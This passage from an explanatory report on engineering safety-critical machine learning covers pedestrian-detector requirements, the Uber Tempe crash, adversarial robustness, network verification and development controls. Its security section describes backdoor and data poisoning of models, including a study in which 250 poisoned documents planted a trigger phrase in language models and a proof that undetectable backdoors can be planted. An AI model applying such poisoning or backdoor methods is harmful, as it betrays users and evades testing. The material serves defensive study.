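3. Detection range: the stopping distance is v × t + v² ÷ 2a, as before. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 + 29 = 39 metres. If the engineers assume only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road (J), it needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres.
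4. Position error: if the detector places a person 2 metres too far away, the car brakes 2 metres too late, so the range becomes 62 metres. Sideways errors are harder to deal with. An error of half a metre can put someone who is waiting on the pavement into the road, and the car brakes for nothing. The engineers have to decide how many needless stops they will accept to avoid one collision (J).
5. Miss rate: suppose society tolerates one collision caused by a missed pedestrian in 100 million kilometres (J), and a car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 10,000 kilometres. The detector may then miss one of those pedestrians in 10,000.
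6. Miss rate per image: suppose the camera takes ten pictures of the pedestrian in the last second before the car must brake, and one detection is enough. If the misses are independent, the detector can afford to miss her in 40% of pictures, because 0.4^10 is about 1 in 10,000. If it always misses her in all ten or in none, it can afford only 0.01%. The truth lies somewhere between, and until the team has measured how misses cluster, it has to guess where (J).

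The data requirements follow from these numbers. The images must show people between 62 and 82 metres away, which the car covers in that last second. The position labels must be accurate to well under half a metre for the team to check the sideways error. To be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. At one encounter every 10,000 kilometres, that means 300 million kilometres of driving, so the team will probably have to stage or simulate most encounters and judge whether they resemble real ones (J).

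The 30,000 encounters support only an overall rate. If the carmaker wants the same confidence for each of the four combinations of day or night and dry weather or rain, it needs 120,000. Three more two-way distinctions, such as child or adult, multiply that by eight, to almost a million. Salay and Czarnecki would use risk to decide which combinations get the most data, which is sensible, though estimating the risk takes judgement too.

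Engineers can write the right-hand side of Rueß and Burton's formula exactly, in metres and seconds, but they lack a definition for "every situation x in S", which includes every pedestrian the car might meet. Step 5 lacks the same definition, because someone still has to decide whether a person on a skateboard, or one lying in the road, counts as a pedestrian.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. This table gives the main changes listed in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

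| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
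| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The detection range was adequate. When the radar first detected her, she was about 107 metres away and the car was doing about 44 mph. In the example above, a car needs 39 metres to stop from that speed. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have added roughly 13 metres and still left half the distance to spare.

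The requirements for predicting where she would go had two faults. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would probably follow the lane, but it did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing only from her movement, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. The software also discarded an object's past positions whenever the classification changed, so each change erased the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road.

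Uber knew that pedestrians might cross away from crosswalks. It trained its safety drivers to expect this, and its cars had driven that stretch of road about 50,000 times, but nobody had built the same expectation into the software.

The safeguards also had faults. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the system waited a second before braking, to guard against false alarms, and didn't warn the operator during that time. If a collision was by then unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving, because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that its systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

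The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash, and its managers rarely checked the videos of operators at work.

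The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The Tempe crash is therefore weak evidence that learned components are unsafe in themselves. The network failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle, which is the kind of case that no definition covers, but the system could still have braked for her if it had kept tracking her as a moving object, whatever her label.

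After the crash, Uber changed both prediction rules and removed the delay before braking. When it simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Uber was testing its own fix on a crash it already knew about. The new software also classified her correctly, so the simulation cannot show how much the new rules contributed. Still, the result suggests that six months of ordinary engineering could fix the faults.

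### What partial specifications can cover

Many safety properties don't need a full definition of a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki want developers to write the strongest partial specification they can, meaning a set of formal conditions that every answer must meet. They also want developers to add requirements for the data. Some conditions limit what may count as a pedestrian, such as the 8-foot rule. Others state what must not affect the answer, such as where the pedestrian is in the picture or whether it is snowing. Context can help too, since a human figure in a shop window is probably a mannequin.

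Developers can use such conditions throughout development. They can look for labels that violate them, make snowy copies of existing images, choose a network type that handles shifted images well, add a penalty to the loss, try to prove that the finished network complies, or check its outputs on the road. Mohseni and colleagues note that Hawkins and colleagues have added a separate stage to the machine-learning life cycle for drawing up safety requirements.

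Networks do not learn these conditions from data alone. Giunchiglia and colleagues checked six leading networks against their 243 requirements for road videos. They report that the networks broke at least one requirement in at least 89% of their predictions, whatever threshold the researchers set for reporting a label. Some of the training labels also broke the requirements, for instance by marking a vehicle as both approaching and driving away.

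Their second example uses health records from UK Biobank, a long-running study of about 500,000 people. The risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five. The researchers trained a separate model for each period from one to ten years and checked whether the predicted risk ever fell as the period grew. It fell for over 99% of patients with neural networks and for about 20% with logistic regression, a simpler method. These figures count patients with even one tiny dip, and the researchers admit that the practical harm is probably small. The more important result for safety work is that the type of model with the lowest accuracy at five years broke the rule least often, so a team that selects for accuracy alone can't assume that its model will meet known requirements.

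However, a detector that never reports a pedestrian can satisfy partial specifications. It meets the 8-foot rule because it never labels anything taller a pedestrian, and it gives the same answer in snow as in sunshine. Only a condition that specifies when the detector must report a pedestrian rules it out, and that condition again depends on the undefined terms "leg" and "torso."

Salay and Czarnecki's best workaround is to require more than is necessary. Engineers cannot fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it conventionally with radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and signal processing. A car that stops for all obstacles also stops for pedestrians, though it makes some needless stops. The substitute doesn't work in every situation. A woman on the kerb is not yet an obstacle, so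 a car that doesn't distinguish pedestrians from other objects would not slow down before she steps out.

### How much of the gap comes from the task

Rueß and Burton advise separating difficulties that come from the task from those that come from the technique. The missing definition of a pedestrian comes from the task, because a team writing rules by hand would lack it too. That team would also have to decide what miss rate is tolerable and which conditions to cover. An examiner who passes a human driver has no definition either, but can rely on the candidate to know what a person is.

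Machine learning introduces a gap between the requirements and the data, and another between the data and the training objective. Developers can narrow both with existing practices, such as checking labels against known rules or giving nearby pedestrians more weight in the loss. The evidence that developers neglect such practices is fairly consistent, though none of it measures how common the neglect is. Most of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed lacked clear requirements for their data. The networks in Giunchiglia's road study were research models, but their developers had ignored rules that any driver could have supplied. The requirements missing at Tempe could have been written in two sentences.

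The task limits how fully developers can specify recognition, but immature practice accounts for much of what else is missing. That limit does not justify using a network where the requirement can be written in full. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers formally decide, before development starts, whether conventional code can acceptably meet a safety requirement, and that they be required to use it if it can. Under that rule, a carmaker could train a network to find pedestrians but would have to use conventional code to calculate the stopping distance.

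## Weaknesses in robustness and security

A pedestrian detector is usually tested on images much like those it was trained on. On the road, the images change, either because of natural conditions such as winter weather or because someone is deliberately trying to make the car err. Critics cite failures of both kinds as signs that machine learning is immature, but only some of these failures support that conclusion.

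### Distribution shift

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's error rate as a sum over every possible input x:

error rate = Σ P(x) × wrong(x)

P(x) is the probability of meeting input x in use, and wrong(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. IEC 61508 has an equivalent measure, the probability that a system fails on a random demand. A test gives a good estimate of this probability only if each kind of input is about as common in the test set as in use.

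Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the inputs it receives in use. Suppose the pedestrian detector is wrong on 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones. If 2% of the test images are foggy, its error rate on the test set is 0.98% + 0.4%, or about 1.4%. On a coast where 30% of driving is in fog, the error rate is 0.7% + 6%, or 6.7%, although the network is unchanged. The team could have foreseen this by breaking the test results down by weather. If the test set had contained no foggy images, the results would not have revealed the problem.

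The National Academies report that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines, and that systems for diagnosing pneumonia or retinal disease do poorly at new hospitals. They also describe a racing drone whose controller learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. Human champions easily outperformed it after the track changed slightly.

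An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. If a network fails on only one image in a million but the attacker can find that image, the low average error rate doesn't protect the network.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Adversarial examples exist partly because images contain so many numbers.

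Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2015 that networks are vulnerable to small input changes because they behave almost linearly over short distances, which lets the effects of many such changes add up. A much simpler program can illustrate this. It multiplies each value in an image by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, which run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, or one grey level. If each value moves one grey level up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.015. If every change pushes the total the same way, it moves by 5.9, almost 400 times as far. Tests with random noise can therefore miss the problem completely.

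*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) warns that a model can score well on its test set without having learned robust features, and that attacks expose this. According to the National Academies, researchers showed in 2018 that stickers on stop signs could make a network classify them as speed-limit signs. Others altered medical scans in ways radiologists could not see, causing models to misdiagnose them.

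Mohseni and colleagues note that engineering guidelines separate safety hazards, such as those from natural disturbances, from security hazards, in which someone exploits a weakness on purpose. Rain is very unlikely to change an image's 150,528 values in the worst possible direction. A developer who faces no attackers should therefore worry more about fog than about adversarial examples, but few developers of road vehicles can assume they face none.

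### What better training has achieved

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for small changes to the images that raise the loss, then trains the network on the changed images. Researchers compare results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a standard set of four automated attacks called AutoAttack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary networks. The table gives the most robust model for each of three image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

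| Images | Largest change to each value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary network on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 grey levels | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 grey levels | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Adversarial training has achieved a great deal, since an ordinary network scores close to zero under these attacks. But the best ImageNet model still misclassifies more than a third of images under attack, and the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack and 95.8% on unaltered images.

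The main drawback of robust networks is lower accuracy on ordinary images. This loss looks larger than it is in the last column of the table, because some of the best ordinary networks have newer designs or more training data. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design, the robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. A pedestrian detector with a similar loss could miss more people every day in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen. The loss has shrunk, though. Robust ImageNet models' average accuracy on unaltered images rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024.

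Training also takes far more computation. Wu and colleagues used 50 million synthetic images, up to 10,000 rounds of training and a ten-step search for harmful changes at every update, for photographs only 32 pixels wide. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching people on CIFAR-10 with the methods of the time would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. People scored only about 90% in that study because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fitted their original labels, so 100% is the wrong target for a model.

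Even these scores may overstate the networks' robustness, since a stronger attack can only lower them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet network correctly classified 48.4% of 1,000 images under a single kind of attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Other kinds of change may reduce accuracy more. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. When they counted the worst result for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

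### Exact verification and ACAS Xu

A proof would rule out failures that an attack might miss. Engineers have come closest to such a proof with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for much avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes.

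Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have and built a program, Reluplex, to check them. One property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Another is that the network advises a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

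The hidden units make such proofs possible because each one does something very simple. It passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 2 and two hidden units, whose output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x)

Each unit can reach 2 on its own, so a quick estimate gives an upper limit of 4 for y. An exact method looks at which units are on. Both cannot be off, because x would have to be below 0 and above 1. That leaves three cases, and in each of them y follows a straight line with an easily calculated maximum:

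- First unit off: y = 1 − x, which is at most 2.
- Both units on: y = x + (1 − x) = 1.
- Second unit off: y = x, which is at most 2.

So y never exceeds 2 for any value of x, which no number of tests could establish because x has infinitely many values. With 300 units there are 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90, and Reluplex succeeded because it could rule out most of them without checking each one.

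Katz's team proved the "straight ahead" property for all 42 networks they checked. They proved another property for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. They also found violations, including one in which a network could advise an unnecessary turn when the aircraft were far apart in altitude. Later verifiers resolve nearly all of these questions within about two minutes each.

The proofs do not establish that the aircraft stay apart. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters, in which the networks give new advice as the aircraft turns. They found cases that ended in collision, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight. The networks were an early research prototype, so this is not evidence against the fielded system. But it shows that a list of ten sensible properties can omit the most important one, that the aircraft do not collide.

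ACAS Xu is also an unusually favourable case. Its inputs are quantities that engineers use in their requirements, so they can express "straight ahead and approaching" directly as ranges of numbers. No one can define "a person in a wheelchair" as ranges of pixel values. For a camera network, verifiers usually check something narrower, such as whether changing each value by up to one grey level can alter the answer for one particular image, and the resulting proof applies only to that image.

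Verifying a deep network is also much harder computationally. Mohseni and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard, so in practice the worst cases can take time exponential in the network's size, though small models with few inputs avoid much of the difficulty. According to Bensalem and colleagues, by 2023 methods for checking robustness to small changes could handle only a limited number of units or changeable inputs. The best current tools can handle some image networks with millions of weights, but mainly for very small changes.

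A proof of robustness may also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to find images that networks misclassified even though a verifier had ruled out such misclassifications.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size but gives a weaker guarantee. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if a share p of all possible noisy copies gives that answer, with p above one half, no change to the image smaller than R can alter it, where

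R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

The formula gives the distance from an image to a straight border between "pedestrian" and every other answer. If noise carries 1% of the image's copies across the border, the border is 2.33σ away. A real network's border isn't straight, but Cohen's team proved that a straight border is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any shape.

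With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is about 1.16. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image, alters each value by 1.16 ÷ √150,528, or about 0.003, which is roughly three-quarters of one grey level. It is enough to take one colour value from darkest to brightest, but not to turn a single black pixel white, which is a change of size 1.73. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each value by half its range makes a change of size 17.3, about 15 times the radius.

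Nobody can measure p exactly because there are too many possible noisy copies. To establish with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, the network must classify 688 copies and give the same answer for all of them. For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, the network would have to run almost 7,000 times a second. Noise with a σ of 0.5, which is half the range from black to white, also leaves many networks unable to recognise what is in the image. On ImageNet, Cohen's team could guarantee correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised that to 71% by removing much of the noise before passing the image to the network.

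Exact verification could support a safety claim for a small controller with a few physical inputs. For a neural network that processes camera images, both methods currently cover only changes much smaller than those caused by a raindrop on the lens.

### Where someone can tamper with development

Adversarial examples leave the network unchanged, but other attacks change the network itself, usually before anyone uses it. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It classes adversarial examples as "evasion", which means altering the inputs of a finished model, and uses "poisoning" for tampering with the data or the model during training. Availability poisoning makes a model worse in general, targeted poisoning changes its answers to a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning makes it misbehave only when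 its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or pattern. The taxonomy also covers privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data and usually matter less for safety.

Someone could tamper with the carmaker's detector at several points:

- Data: the carmaker's own cars take many of the images, but contractors label them, and other images may come from the web. An outsider who controls some of the images or labels can influence what the network learns.
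- Pretrained models: teams often start from a network that another organisation has trained on a large public collection. They inherit any backdoor in it, and further training may not remove it. Some model files can also run code when somebody opens them.
- Libraries: training depends on many pieces of free software. For several days in December 2022, people who installed test versions of PyTorch, a leading machine-learning library, also received a malicious package.
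- Updates: carmakers send new weights to cars already on the road, so someone who gains control of that channel can replace a network that has passed every test.

The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) treats data poisoning, backdoors and supply-chain attacks as a sequence. Poisoned data corrupts training, the corruption persists in the weights as a backdoor, and the supply chain delivers the compromised model to other users. Records of where data and models came from make tampering harder to carry out and easier to trace, but they cannot show that a trusted supplier's model is clean.

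### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) reports that, in experiments, the number of poisoned samples an attacker needed stayed nearly constant as the training dataset grew. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make large language models fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. The research team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

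Researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

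Spot checks of the training data would probably miss the poisoned documents. If the average document had 1,000 tokens (word fragments), the largest model's training data would contain about 260 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones. Ordinary tests of the finished model would not reveal the poisoning either, unless one happened to include the trigger.

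The study has considerable limits. Models are easy to teach to produce gibberish, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found more harmful behaviours harder to plant. The company also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. In the team's tests with a different backdoor, further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted at this stage survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, rather than writing enough of them.

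Later studies found different effects of model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poisoned data that biased models towards a favoured answer. After training to follow instructions, the smallest models kept about 40% of the bias, while models with around a billion weights kept less than 15%. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), attacks worked better as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights. The two studies targeted different behaviours, so both results may be right, but neither is yet a sound basis for predicting how a much larger model would respond. These experiments on text show that a low percentage of bad data is not, by itself, evidence of safety, but they don't show how many images it would take to poison a pedestrian detector.

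### Whether the weaknesses show immaturity

A weakness counts against machine learning as a discipline only if developers could reasonably have avoided it, or if they rely on a network without knowing its limits. Glass is brittle, but that does not make glassmaking an immature trade, since engineers know roughly what load breaks a pane and design for it.

Some practice has been poor by that standard. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences against adversarial examples. Seven relied on an effect that made attacks harder to find without making the network much more robust. They defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part. The inventors had not tested their defences hard enough, which independent testers might well have noticed. Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for such tests in 2019, and AutoAttack later automated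 part of it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still cites the checklist's warning that researchers often measure robustness improperly. Bunzel found that papers on robust models almost never report what an ordinary network would have scored, so readers can't see how much performance was lost. Testing a diagnostic model only on scans from the hospital that supplied its training data is a similar fault that developers can correct without any new theory.

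Adversarial examples themselves are weaker evidence of bad practice. In 2019 Nicolas Ford and colleagues applied a theorem about bell curves to them, which leads to the smoothing formula again. Suppose a program misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, with σ = 0.1. Then at least half of those copies lie within 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, of an image it gets wrong. If that distance is spread evenly across the image, each value changes by less than a fifth of a grey level. Cutting the error rate to one in a billion raises the distance only to 0.6, still less than half a grey level per value. The theorem holds for any program, including one that people wrote by hand. Because images have so many values, any recogniser that makes occasional errors in noise will have errors very close to most of the noisy images, so developers can be blamed for the error rate but not for how close the errors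 are.

Backdoors are especially hard to find in trained models. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. For some kinds of model, including one that uses the random features from Rahimi and Recht's award-winning paper, even a buyer who inspects all the weights cannot find it. The proof concerns special constructions, and real attackers are probably less careful. Still, a carmaker that buys a trained network has to trust the supplier or control the training.

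Conventional software has versions of most of these problems. The Ariane 5 failure resembles a distribution shift, since software that had worked on Ariane 4 was reused on a rocket with a different trajectory. In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues fed random characters to standard Unix programs and crashed or hung between a quarter and a third of them. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, had explained in 1984 how a compiler could insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, left security out of their review of 217 papers because it is a major issue in all systems. Formal proof is also limited for conventional software. Bensalem and colleagues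 say traditional verification can handle up to several thousand lines of code.

Conventional developers have an advantage in repair. They can correct a faulty line and explain why the fault has gone, whereas a team that retrains a network on foggy images can only measure whether it now does better in fog. Bensalem and colleagues observe that safety engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional program is "possibly perfect", meaning it may contain no faults. They doubt that anyone could say this of a learned model for a real-world task, because its failures are too easy to find.

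## What control over development would require

Developers who cannot build a faultless network need to know how each step of their work affects the faults that remain. Process control gives them this knowledge if they can state, repeat, trace and justify each step, and predict its result within known limits. They also have to manage changes, because they retrain networks often. Existing methods meet some of these conditions much better than others.

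| Condition | What existing methods achieve | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Each step is specified | Developers can write down the operating domain, the data they want and the error rates they will accept | A way to show that the list of conditions is complete |
| Each step is repeatable | With strict controls, a team can rebuild a network exactly | Assurance that slightly different data will give a similar network |
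| Each step is traceable | Records can link a network to its data, code and settings | A link from a particular mistake to the weights or images that caused it |
| Each step is justified | Experiments can show that a choice helped in the cases tested | A reason to expect it to help in the next system |
| Results are predictable | Scaling laws forecast average loss, and repeated runs show how much results vary | Forecasts of rare, dangerous errors |
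| Changes are managed | A team can rerun all its tests after retraining | A way to tell which behaviours a change has left alone |

A disciplined team can already repeat its training runs and trace the data behind them. Justification and prediction are harder because they require knowledge of how training behaves, which better records don't supply. Managing change is hard for the same reason. *A Research Agenda to Bridge Machine Learning and Safety Engineering* (National Academies, 2025) calls for new methods for managing change because small changes to data, parameters or configuration can have very large effects on a system's behavior.

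### Controls on the data

Safety engineers have to set requirements for data before it is collected, whereas machine-learning researchers usually start with data that already exists. The National Academies' *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) suggests starting with a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and stating the amount and variety of data required for each.

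To decide how much data to collect, developers can train on growing portions of the data they have and plot the accuracy. If each doubling of the umbrella images cuts the detector's misses of people under umbrellas by a fifth, halving the misses takes about three doublings, so a team with 3,000 such images needs roughly 24,000 in total. The curve may flatten before then, but the team has a reason for its target and will notice if the forecast fails.

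The National Academies also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and treating agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is a fairly weak sign if the teams have similar experience. For example, two teams of engineers who drive to work in daylight may both forget to require that a car detect children after dark.

In a label audit, a second person labels a random sample of images without seeing the first person's work, and someone resolves the differences. If 300 randomly chosen images turn out to have no errors, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the images have any. The auditor must search whole images, because checking only the existing boxes will never reveal a pedestrian whom nobody boxed. An audit can't correct a bad instruction. If labellers are told to skip half-hidden people, both will skip them and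 their labels will agree.

Such audits matter even for famous datasets. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong.

The team then has to keep track of the data. Each image needs a record of where and when it was taken, which camera was used, and who labelled it. Each version of the dataset needs a fingerprint, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. If a labelling contractor turns out to have been careless, the team can then find that contractor's images and every network trained on them. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) also proposes a dataset specification, derived from the operating domain, that lists the attributes to record for every sample and the rules for verifying them.

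### Controls on training and selection

A fixed recipe specifies the data version, code, settings, software libraries, hardware and random seed. The team should also record how it arrived at the recipe, including the runs it abandoned.

Developers should set the rule for choosing a model before they see the test results. The carmaker might decide to reject any detector that misses more than 2.5% of pedestrians or more than 4% of wheelchair users, and to choose, of the rest, the one with the fewest false alarms. Without such a rule, engineers can compare several measures afterwards and pick the one that favours the detector they already like. If the rule turns out to be a poor one, they can change it, but they should record why and test the new choice on fresh data.

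Repeating the training with different seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. The rarer the bad result, the more runs a team needs to find it. If 2% of seeds produce a bad network, the team needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Few teams can afford that for a large network. They can run the experiment on a smaller version, but then they have to show that the large one varies in the same way.

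The ablation studies that Rahimi recommended, which test a system with a component removed, are much more informative when the team repeats each training run with different random seeds. Suppose the miss rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and the team wants to know whether its synthetic fog images help. If it trains one network with them and one without, a difference of 0.8 points could easily be luck. With ten networks of each kind, a difference in the averages of more than about 0.3 points probably means that the images matter. Removing one component at a time can still mislead. If two components do the same job, removing either one will change nothing, and an engineer may wrongly conclude that both are useless.

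### Sealed tests, tools and retraining

A sealed test set is one that developers never see. A separate team collects the images, runs the chosen network on them and counts the runs. The National Academies want this team to write its own data requirements as well, so that the test does not share the developers' blind spots. Every detailed result that reaches the developers makes the test set slightly less independent of their work. If they learn that the detector failed on cyclists in rain and fix that specific failure, the set no longer gives an unbiased estimate of performance in those cases.

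Recht, who shared the 2017 award with Rahimi, later measured how much harm repeated use of a test set does. In 2019 he and his colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing networks scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. This suggests that years of reuse had done less damage than slight differences in how people chose the images. A carmaker has less room for such error, because it must decide whether a network meets a limit, and its rarest categories may contain only a few dozen pictures.

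Development tools also need checks. If a scoring program skips every image for which the network returns no answer, it will leave out the missed pedestrians. An engineer can catch this by giving the program results with 37 planted misses and seeing whether it counts 37. The same kind of test works for labelling software, simulators and the programs that compress a network.

Thales' white paper *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* accepts AI tools that write requirements and AI tools that check them, but advises against using AI for both on the same project. The two tools might share a fault and so fail to expose each other's mistakes.

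A reviewer should treat every retrained network as a new design. For a pedestrian detector, the reviewer needs a list of the pedestrians that the old network found and the new one misses, because an improved average score can hide these errors. It helps if the team decides beforehand which new errors would block the release. The cautious course is to repeat every test, but this may take longer than the time between updates.

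### A stable recipe that is not capable

The following example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. A carmaker trains its pedestrian detector 30 times, changing only the seed, and measures each network's miss rate on the same 20,000 pedestrians. The mean is 2.0% and the standard deviation is 0.3 points. Factory engineers usually draw control limits three standard deviations either side of the mean:

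lower limit = 2.0 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.1%

upper limit = 2.0 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.9%

A process is stable if its results stay between these limits and show no trend. The results from all 30 networks meet both conditions, so the recipe is stable. If the next run gives 3.4%, the seed is unlikely to be the cause, and the team should look for something else that changed, such as a corrupted batch of images.

A stable process can still give results that are not good enough. Suppose the safety requirement allows a miss rate of at most 2.5%. A capability index compares the room between the mean and the requirement with the spread of the results:

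index = (2.5 − 2.0) ÷ (3 × 0.3) = 0.56

An index of 1 means the requirement is three standard deviations above the mean, and manufacturers often ask for 1.33. At 0.56 the recipe is not capable, and about 5% of runs will fail the requirement if miss rates follow a bell curve. The team could reach 1.33 by lowering the mean to 1.3%, which probably requires better data or a better design, or by keeping the mean and cutting the standard deviation to about 0.125 points, which requires steadier training.

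The index is reliable only if the spread is estimated well. If the carmaker had trained five networks instead of 30 and found the same standard deviation of 0.3 points, the true value could plausibly be anything from 0.18 to 0.86. If it had tested them on 2,000 pedestrians rather than 20,000, chance alone could produce a spread of about 0.3 points among equally good networks. Coakley and Gundersen also found that many scores do not follow a bell curve, and for those scores the 5% figure may be quite inaccurate.

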